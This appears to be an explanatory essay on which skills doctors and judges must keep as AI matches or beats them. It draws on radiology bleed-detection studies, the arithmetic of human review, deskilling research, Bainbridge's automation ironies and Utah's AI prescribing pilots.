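# Retaining human competence in domains where machines outperform people

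## What is at issue when a machine does expert work better

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat trained professionals at some tasks, such as reading medical scans and working out a diagnosis. In medicine, the courts and any other field that licenses its experts, someone has to decide which skills people must keep, whether a person should check each decision of a machine that makes fewer errors than they do, and whether those who rely on the machine need to be able to understand its decisions. Aviation and nuclear power faced earlier forms of these questions when automatic controls took over much of their routine work.

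A first example is finding a bleed inside the skull. After a fall or a sudden headache, a hospital takes a CT scan (X-ray slices of the head) and a radiologist checks it for blood. At one large emergency hospital in Stockholm, the on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, reads the scan first, and a board-certified colleague reads it again within a few days. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three AI products on 3,902 of these scans, 176 of which showed a bleed. The best product, Aidoc's, flagged 159 of the 176 (90.3%), while the on-call reader found 152 (86.4%) and the second reader 168 (95.5%). Aidoc's product also raised 39 false alarms, compared with 21 for the on-call reader.

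The Stockholm department plans to bring the Aidoc software into its daily work and could do so in more than one way. Under *human review*, a professional sees each AI decision and may overrule it before it takes effect. An *override* replaces the AI's decision with another, and it is a *wrongful override* if the AI's decision was correct, as when a tired radiologist dismisses a flag over a real bleed. Under *delegation*, the hospital lets the software's output settle the matter, so an unflagged scan goes into the file as normal. Delegation can also come about by default, since a radiologist who signs whatever the software proposes has in effect delegated the decision. An *autonomous AI* makes decisions that take effect without a professional approving each of them.

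### What it means to outperform a professional

A system *outperforms* professionals when it makes fewer or less harmful errors than they do, on a stated task and a stated mix of cases. The Stockholm figures show why the definition needs these qualifications. If every error counts equally, the on-call reader did better, with 45 errors (24 missed bleeds and 21 false alarms) against the software's 56 (17 and 39). If errors are weighted by harm, the order can reverse. The software missed seven fewer bleeds but raised 18 more false alarms, so it did better if a missed bleed is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. Järlevi and colleagues consider misses the more serious error, because a follow-up scan or a longer stay under observation usually clears up a false alarm. They also warn that in older patients a false alarm can lead doctors to withhold blood thinners, sometimes with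 severe results. The difference in bleeds found was small enough to be due to chance.

At Geneva University Hospitals, software from the same company did clearly worse than residents (doctors in specialist training). *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 2,153 emergency scans, among which bleeds were more than three times as common as in Stockholm. The software found 84% of the bleeds, while residents found 96.4% and raised far fewer false alarms. The comparison probably favours the residents a little, because their answers were checked against a senior radiologist's final report, which had started from the resident's own draft. That seems unlikely to account for a gap of 12 points.

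Average accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of cases are missed. The software found 97.7% of the Geneva cases with several types of bleed, about as many as the residents did. But it found only two of eight chronic subdural haematomas (older blood beneath the brain's outer membrane, which looks darker on a scan than fresh blood), while the residents found all eight. Eight cases are very few, though Pedrini and colleagues note that studies at other hospitals found similar trouble with small and faint bleeds.

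A system can outperform people overall and still fail a whole class of patients. This is possible because overall sensitivity, the share of bleeds found, is the average of the sensitivities for each type of bleed, weighted by how common each type is. Chronic subdural haematomas made up 8 of the 331 bleeds in Geneva. A system that missed all eight and found every other bleed would have a sensitivity of 97.6%, higher than the residents'.

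For the same reason, a good average across the literature is a poor guide to any one product. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a pooled analysis of 51 studies, reports a sensitivity of 94.5%. In Stockholm, the two products that competed with Aidoc's found 61.4% and 63.6% of the bleeds, though both had regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States. Only *validation* reveals such differences, which means testing a system's decisions against known outcomes on cases not used to train it. Järlevi and colleagues advise hospitals to do this locally before using a product.

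It also matters whether the test used real patients or written cases, because in a written case a clinician has already decided which facts matter. Partly for this reason, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark tests cannot measure clinical ability (reported in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*). The physician Robert Wachter grants that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts, but points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople supplied the facts. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler answer, in a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's symptoms. This is a fair objection. They cite instead a study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned the patients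 itself and recommended better treatment than the physicians did. But the visits were easy ones, mostly for respiratory and urinary complaints, and according to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases.

### Doctors, judges and AI in late 2026

AI now does much better than doctors on written and simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight comparisons with physicians, and AI scored higher in all of them. OpenAI's o1 model scored 89% on questions about managing patients, where physicians scored 34%. On 76 real emergency cases, working from text alone, it reached the right or nearly right diagnosis 67.1% of the time, against 55.3% for physicians. Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them. In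 October 2026 Microsoft announced a diagnostic system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). However, when researchers tested 31 language models for harmful advice, the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and high scores on tests of medical knowledge only moderately predicted safety. How well AI reads scans varies by product and hospital, as Stockholm and Geneva show.

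Judges' performance is harder to measure than doctors'. A biopsy or a second scan can prove a doctor wrong, but most rulings have no such test, so experiments that give language models and judges the same written case measure only how closely each follows the law. Some predictions can be checked, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, but only for defendants whom a judge released. A claim that AI outperforms judges can therefore be true of particular tasks, but nobody has shown that it is true of the job as a whole.

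### The skills at stake

A radiologist's competence is really several skills, and a hospital could keep some of them while letting others go:

- Doing the task. Someone who can read the scan to an acceptable standard with the AI switched off has *unaided competence*.
- Checking the task. *Checking skill* is the ability to recognise errors in work done by someone or something else, without an automated checker.
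- Taking over when the system fails, which includes noticing that it has failed.
- Setting goals and weighing values. How many false alarms one missed bleed is worth is a question of this sort, and so is how much risk to the public justifies jailing a person who has not yet stood trial.
- Explaining the decision to the person who has to live with it.

Checking may be harder to separate from doing than the list suggests. Many of the Aidoc false alarms in Stockholm were plain artefacts or normal anatomy, which a radiologist can dismiss at a glance. But the software also missed bleeds in 17 of the 3,704 scans it left unflagged, about one in 218. To catch those, somebody has to read unflagged scans from scratch, which is the original task with very few bleeds to find. The on-call readers, who worked without the software, found ten of the 17.

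### How oversight can work

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call oversight effective when it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to do this, from least to most difficult.

In a *handover*, a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The urgent care AI that made no recommendation in a fifth of cases left those patients entirely to a physician. The person must be able to do the work unaided and know enough about the situation to take over midway. *Error detection* means spotting a bad output and deciding whether to override it. This takes checking skill, which doesn't help if the error leaves no visible trace or if there is no useful way to intervene. *Synergy* is joint performance better than either the person or the machine could manage alone. The person has to rely on the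 machine where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong, which takes checking skill and an accurate sense of their own weak spots and the machine's.

The hope for synergy depends on people and machines making different mistakes. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that an on-call reader working with the Aidoc software would find 96.0% of bleeds with no extra false alarms. They assumed a reader who accepts every correct flag and rejects every false one, so the figure is a ceiling, and they expect less in practice. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) compared three AI services in Moscow with radiologists who could consult the AI's results. Out of 1,101 bleeds, the services missed 45 and the radiologists 12, with none missed by both. Some shared misses may have gone uncounted, because the experts who decided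 what counted as a bleed could see both sets of answers and could easily have overlooked a bleed that everyone else had missed. The services also raised 293 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' four. Because the radiologists were improving on weaker machines, the study doesn't show how people would affect the results of a stronger one.

All of this concerns real-time review, in which someone checks the output for one patient before it does harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish it from *systemic* oversight, which examines a system's record over many cases, and *compliance* oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. In systemic oversight, a clinical safety officer might notice accuracy drifting over some weeks, and a hospital committee might then restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. Neither has to read any single scan better than the machine, but judging the record requires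 knowing the right answers. To establish those in Stockholm, a radiologist had to review 385 disputed or positive scans, and a neuroradiologist settled the doubtful ones, so some people must still be able to read scans well.

Effective oversight also takes more than skill. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for it: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to, control over one's conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. They gave computer scientists and psychologists 82 AI-graded student answers and 20 minutes to check them. Participants often went through every answer one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

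### How skills and attention can fail

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The best-known medical example is a Polish study of experienced colonoscopists, described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). When working without AI, they found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics had introduced it than before. *Never-skilling* happens when trainees fail to acquire a skill because AI did the work they would have learned from. Stockholm's on-call readers are mostly trainees, and doing those first readings is part of how they become second readers. Lenharo also describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Engineers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the rest, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code. One short exercise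 cannot show the effect of years of such work, but this weakness is a concern because reviewers need to diagnose errors.

*Mis-skilling* means learning wrong habits or beliefs from an AI's errors. A trainee whose software never marks chronic subdural haematomas could learn to read the dark crescent they form on a CT scan as normal.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. It is a failure of attention and can affect someone whose skills are intact. A radiologist might report a calcified vessel as a bleed because the software coloured it, or skim past a real bleed because the software marked nothing.

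### Three senses of explanation

People who ask for "explainable AI" can mean different things. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. One example is a score that adds points for a defendant's age and past convictions, which anyone can recalculate. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method that approximates the model. Engineers can offer one for the neural networks that read scans, which are far too complex for a person to follow. *Stated reasons* are a justification in ordinary language, written by a person or an AI, such as a judge's opinion or the paragraph a chatbot attaches to its diagnosis. Whether a person or an AI wrote them, they may not reflect what produced the decision.

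Checking a machine's answer is easily confused with understanding the reason for it. For example, some scan-reading software lays a coloured heatmap over a suspected bleed. The heatmap helps a radiologist check the result by showing where to look, but it does not show why the model classified that area as blood.

### The positions and what divides them

The boldest position is that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians with or without AI in the thinking parts of medicine, as Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association insists that doctors stay in the loop and remain central to care. A related position, which goes back to the psychologist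 Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation, is that professionals must stay able to do the work themselves, because automation takes away the practice they will need when it fails. An intermediate view is that people can let their unaided performance lapse so long as they keep their judgement and their ability to check the machine's work. People who share any of these positions may still disagree about explanation. Some hold that nobody may properly delegate a decision to a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, and others that a good enough validated record is sufficient.

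Part of this disagreement is about values, and evidence will not settle that part. Much of the rest depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether human review improves the decisions of a machine that already outperforms the reviewer, or whether reviewers wrongly override the machine more often than they catch its errors. The second is how fast skills fade when people use AI, and whether some skills grow. The third is whether explanations help people catch a machine's errors or only make them more likely to agree with it. The case for keeping people as checkers depends partly on the answer.

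## The case for letting a better AI work without human review

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argue that once AI is reliably better than physicians, a physician who steps in to correct it will probably make the results worse. Most medical organisations instead want AI to assist doctors and leave the decisions to them, which is why the American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence". In his book *A Giant Leap*, Robert Wachter predicts that physicians aided by AI will give the best care, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

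They limit the argument to what they call cognitive medical tasks. The essay's opening, which Khosla Ventures has posted online, lists five at which AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians: getting relevant information from patients, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The claim does not cover surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures. It also leaves out radiology, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. That fits the mixed results from Stockholm and Geneva.

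Most of the evidence advocates cite comes from simulated cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies. In one, physicians rated 159 simulated consultations on how well the patient's complaints were drawn out, and 97% of ratings were favourable for Google's AMIE system, against 50% for human doctors. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians and spent 19% less on tests, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of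 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Even if an AI outperforms physicians, they could still be useful as checkers, because a weaker player can spot a stronger one's mistake. The case against human review therefore also depends on the claim that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats people and AI working together. The evidence cited for this claim includes pooled experiments from medicine and other fields, and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and overrule a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Chess is also cited, because by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. The comparison is loose, because a chess program has the whole board in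 view, while a medical AI has only what somebody has told it or measured.

The authors expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for real use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". They caution that in a few recent studies physicians still did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with atypical features, and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing.

Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod disclosed a stake in a primary care start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company would save a good deal of money if the AI didn't need supervision. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked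 the journal for publishing the essay. These interests are a reason to look at how the authors chose their evidence, though they don't refute the argument. The authors set aside a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is defensible, given how fast the models have improved. But by the same standard, their own evidence on how doctors and AI perform together, some of which comes from GPT-4, is also out of date.

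### The arithmetic of review

Whether human review reduces errors depends on the AI's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (*c*), and the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides (*f*). The error rate after review is *e* × (1 − *c*) + *f* × (1 − *e*), where the first term covers the errors the reviewer left in place and the second covers the errors the reviewer introduced. Review lowers the error rate only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*).

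Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors (*c*) and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions (*f*). If the AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 15% of them wrong, the reviewer fixes 600 of the 1,500 errors and spoils 255 of the 8,500 correct decisions, which lowers the error rate to 11.55%. If a better AI gets 5% wrong, the same reviewer fixes 200 of the 500 errors but spoils 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions, which raises the error rate to 5.85%. Review adds errors in the second case because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. For this reviewer, review increases errors once the AI's error rate falls below *f* / (*c* + *f*), or about 7%.

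| AI's error rate | Error rate after this review | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to fix an error than to spoil a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11.55% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 5.85% | 19 |
| 1% | 3.57% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 3.06% | 999 |

The reviewer in the example is about 13 times as likely to fix an error as to spoil a correct decision, which is enough for review to reduce errors only in the first row. The last row corresponds to Emanuel's point in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to add a mistake than to remove one. For review to reduce errors in that case, a doctor who catches 40% of them could wrongly override at most about one in 2,500 correct decisions. People who see a machine get nearly everything right would presumably overrule it less often, so *f* would fall below 3%.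 But they would probably also look less hard for errors, so *c* would fall too.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. With the 5% AI, the reviewer fixes 200 errors and adds 285, so review still reduces harm if the errors it removes are on average more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the ones it adds. That could easily be true of prescribing, where a reviewer might stop some dangerous drug combinations but delay some harmless refills. Review could also increase harm, if most wrongful overrides dismissed real warnings. The reviewer's time costs money either way.

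The calculation also assumes that someone reviews every decision. Suppose the AI with the 5% error rate marks 2,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and 340 of its 500 errors are among them. A reviewer who sees only those 2,000 fixes 136 errors and spoils about 50 correct decisions, lowering the overall error rate to roughly 4.1%. The same reviewer now helps because a larger share of the decisions they see are wrong. This works only if the AI's errors are concentrated among the decisions it marks as uncertain. The urgent care AI that made no recommendation in about a fifth of cases was a crude version of the same idea, though it handed those cases over entirely. Selective review weakens the general claim that human involvement makes results worse, since a hospital can let the AI decide most cases alone and use reviewers only where they reduce errors.

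A third complication is that people and machines can make the same mistakes. If both learned from the same textbooks, or if the doctor has read the machine's answer first, the doctor may miss the very errors that review is meant to catch. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians given AI advice with planted errors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for colleagues given accurate advice. Better machines may make this worse, because the mistakes that disappear first are likely to be the obvious ones, and *c* will then fall along with *e*. But the overlap can also be small. In Moscow, the radiologists and the AI services missed none of the same bleeds. So a hospital can't take *c* from a trial of another system, and has to measure how many of its own system's errors its staff catch.

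The authors also use deskilling, usually an argument for restricting AI, to argue for delegating more to it. They expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose skill. A reviewer who is losing skill fixes fewer of the AI's errors (*c* falls) and spoils more of its correct decisions (*f* rises). If *c* fell from 40% to 25% and *f* rose from 3% to 5%, review would raise a 15% error rate to 15.5% instead of cutting it to 11.55%.

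This prediction about reviewers is reasonable, but it is a partly circular reason to delegate. Delegation takes away still more practice, which contributes to the weakness that is supposed to justify it. It also leaves fewer people who can take over when the machine is down. Emanuel grants some of this. He told Southwick that when a power cut or a cyberattack knocks computers offline, hospitals will need skilled doctors who do not rely solely on AI.

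### Replies from the AMA and from Sumant Ranji

The AMA answered within days. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine. An AMA framework released the same week similarly lists responsibilities that stay with the physician.

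Much of this is compatible with the essay. If medicine is more than diagnosis and prescribing, that is a reason to keep doctors for the rest of it, but not yet a reason to have them check each diagnosis. Wachter makes a better version of the objection by comparing physicians to doormen, whose other work people notice only after an automatic door has replaced them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in the exchange that Wachter published, that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They add that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that geriatricians' guidelines advise against. These figures show that there is a lot of room for improvement, but not that an AI would have done better with the same patients.

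Whyte also objected more directly that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict the paper's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report on an article in *Wired*. Emanuel answered that the forecast is for about four years from now, and that AI will surely be far more advanced by then. He is probably right about accuracy, but that doesn't support the claim that AI *already* rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks. That claim has to rest on the few studies of real care, chiefly the one of 461 online visits mentioned earlier. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations in that study were rated optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. However, Sensible Medicine notes that the physicians who judged the answers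 were not blinded.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care to question whether such scores measure the right thing. People in that field assess structures (such as staffing and equipment), processes (what clinicians do, such as taking a history, choosing a test or following a guideline) and outcomes (what happens to patients). They learned that better process scores do not necessarily mean better care. Some processes are strongly linked to outcomes, but hospitals have widely adopted other measures on weak evidence, and measures often leave out trust, communication and unintended harm. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

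The authors could answer that the Kenyan clinicians kept the decisions, so the trial tested AI as an assistant, the arrangement they expect to disappoint. They could also say that Ranji's standard applies to human review. Anyone who argues that a doctor's signature should be compulsory because it protects patients should have to show that it improves outcomes. Some of the processes also matter in themselves, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis is unlikely to get the right treatment.

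These are good answers, but they don't supply the missing evidence from real care. Ranji wants studies that compare AI with clinicians in real care and track outcomes, safety and patients' experience. Emanuel also wants real-world trials, and told Southwick that they are rare because nobody has settled who approves autonomous AI, who is liable for its mistakes and who pays for it.

### Testing the machine instead of each decision

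Doctors pass exams, work under supervision for some years and then make most decisions without anyone reviewing them at the time, though they remain subject to complaints and audits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering something similar for medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or other content. It set out the idea in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

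The FDA would first rate each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently it acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing a person towards an action, to acting by itself. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The FDA could then require more evidence for riskier functions. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that functions for patients may need extra safeguards because lay users are less likely to recognise an error.

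The next step would be a *competency assessment*, modelled loosely on how physicians train and qualify. The developer would test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm its performance in clinical use. According to MedTech Dive, one reason for this approach is that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. Monitoring would continue after approval, and the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

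Much depends on whom the machine has to match. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* gives two possible standards from the paper, a panel of qualified clinicians who reach a consensus or "a median clinician in practice". The second is easier to meet, and a device that only just met it would do no better than about half of all clinicians. It would help patients who would otherwise see a weak doctor or none, but give worse care to those who would otherwise see a good one.

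The comparison with doctors also has limits. An exam samples a doctor's knowledge, and examiners trust that someone who passes also has ordinary good sense. That assumption is less safe for language models, because their scores on medical knowledge predict harmful advice only moderately well. A flaw in a widely used model also affects every patient it applies to at once, not just one doctor's patients. Unlike a doctor, a device built on a language model can change overnight if the company supplying the model updates it, so the FDA wants to know how device makers would detect and respond to such updates.

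### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is already trying a version of this. In January 2026 it approved a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, covering 192 drugs. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements for selected companies and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in health. It may not start or alter a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and it passes patients it finds ineligible to a doctor. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes this happening to its reporter, who tried to renew a prescription that would normally have qualified.

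Utah's prescription renewal pilot reduces physician review in stages, but accounts of the stages differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who writes that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%.

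A second pilot goes further, and since October 2026 has let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The 12-month contract bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*). This settles the liability question for one product, though Emanuel names it as an obstacle everywhere else.

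The early stages include too few cases to show that serious errors are very rare. If a physician checks 100 patients' prescriptions and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the usual 95% standard. After 250 cases without a serious error, the limit is about 1.2%, and it takes around 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. These figures assume that the physician would notice an error. A limit of about 1% may be good enough for acne creams and routine renewals, but not for drugs where one mistake can kill.

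Sampling in the last stage provides systemic oversight, which is mainly useful for finding repeated mistakes, rather than a review of each case. A 10% sample misses nine out of ten isolated errors, so it gives the individual patient little protection. But if the AI repeats the same mistake, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one instance by the 22nd time. Repeated mistakes are what one would most fear from a single model that serves everyone, though sampling reveals them only if a physician can recognise them.

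Few results are available so far. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That is reassuring about safety, but it can't show that the system is better than physicians, because any case where the system is right and they are wrong lowers the agreement rate. About three months after launch, physicians were still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the company rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and its supervisors as minor to moderate. Outside testers, however, found weaknesses that someone trying to abuse the system might exploit.

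Utah's medical board was not persuaded, and by July 2026 it wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The physician Eric Bressman had already called the scheme "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). The state office itself says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet. It scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety is clearer, so it can't answer Ranji's question of whether patients end up better off until then.

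## The case for keeping professionals able to work without AI

Even Emanuel expects hospitals to need doctors who can manage when the computers are down. Such doctors may be hard to find by then, because automation takes away the daily work that keeps people competent. The argument is therefore for keeping a reserve of people who can work without AI. It does not require anyone to review each of the AI's decisions, so even someone who thinks such reviews worsen the results of a better machine can accept the argument.

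### The work that automation leaves behind

The classic statement of this case is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate, which are rarely easy. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

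Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a novice again. Yet people usually have to take over because something is already wrong, when they need to be more skilled than average. Diagnosis suffers too, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall that knowledge more easily if they use it often.

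An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. A person who has to step in immediately does not have that time, and neither does a physician who takes over the care of a deteriorating patient from an AI.

Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Engineers also install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work, which Bainbridge calls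 "an impossible task". This part of the paper supports Emanuel's side as much as his opponents'. A person who cannot check a superior machine in real time may still do the work tolerably when the machine is off, which is all a reserve has to do.

In Bainbridge's day, most of the people overseeing automated plants had once been manual operators. She feared that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If she was right, early experience with AI in hospitals could mislead people for a long time. The doctors at a hospital that introduces AI today trained without it, so the arrangement may look safe until they retire.

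The final irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems as well as responses to known faults.

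Some of this applies only loosely to medicine and the courts. Bainbridge's operators controlled a process that kept moving while they thought. An anaesthetist is in a similar position, but a radiologist looks at a still image and a judge can usually reserve a decision overnight. Her points about diagnosis and the next generation apply better. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend them to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. People who supervise agents have to approve one request after another, and after a while they stop paying close attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want employers to rotate overseers and set aside work that preserves their skills, though they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

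### Trainees who check answers before they can produce them

Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Daniel West make the corresponding argument about training in "No Struggle, No Mastery", a May 2026 opinion article in *JAMA*. According to a summary on an AI research blog, *No Struggle, No Doctor* (2026), they think never-skilling is a bigger risk than deskilling. Doctors learn to reason by separating the clues that matter from those that don't, listing possible diagnoses, revising the list as results come in, and sometimes finding that the obvious answer was wrong. This effort builds the skill. If an AI lists the diagnoses before a resident has committed to one, the resident skips that effort and may not notice, because a fluent answer is easy to mistake for one's own understanding. Keren and colleagues want medical educators to redesign training with this risk in mind, but they do not propose a ban.

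*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a resident planning the repair of a complicated fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the resident reads the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If software supplies the classification and the plan at once, the resident could become very good at "verifying an answer without learning how to generate one". An experienced surgeon can test the software's plan against years of earlier cases, but the resident has few to draw on.

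The physician Rachael Bedard sees the same difference between generations in her own work. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), she writes that she uses AI all the time but worries about what it means for her students and residents. This is one doctor's impression, but it is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Seniority doesn't always protect a doctor either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that someone with long general experience may have little or none with a particular disease, which leaves them in much the same position as a resident when they encounter it.

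An obvious objection is that people raised similar concerns about earlier tools. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite pooled analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also suggest that AI might differ, because a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas generative AI can do the whole problem. They call this a hypothesis with limited support. It suggests that the effect on skill depends heavily on which part of the work the AI does. Software that gathers a patient's old test results saves a resident some tedious work, but software that proposes the diagnosis does the part the resident most needs to practise. Studies of colonoscopy, flying and coding have found signs of skill loss, though researchers dispute how much these studies prove.

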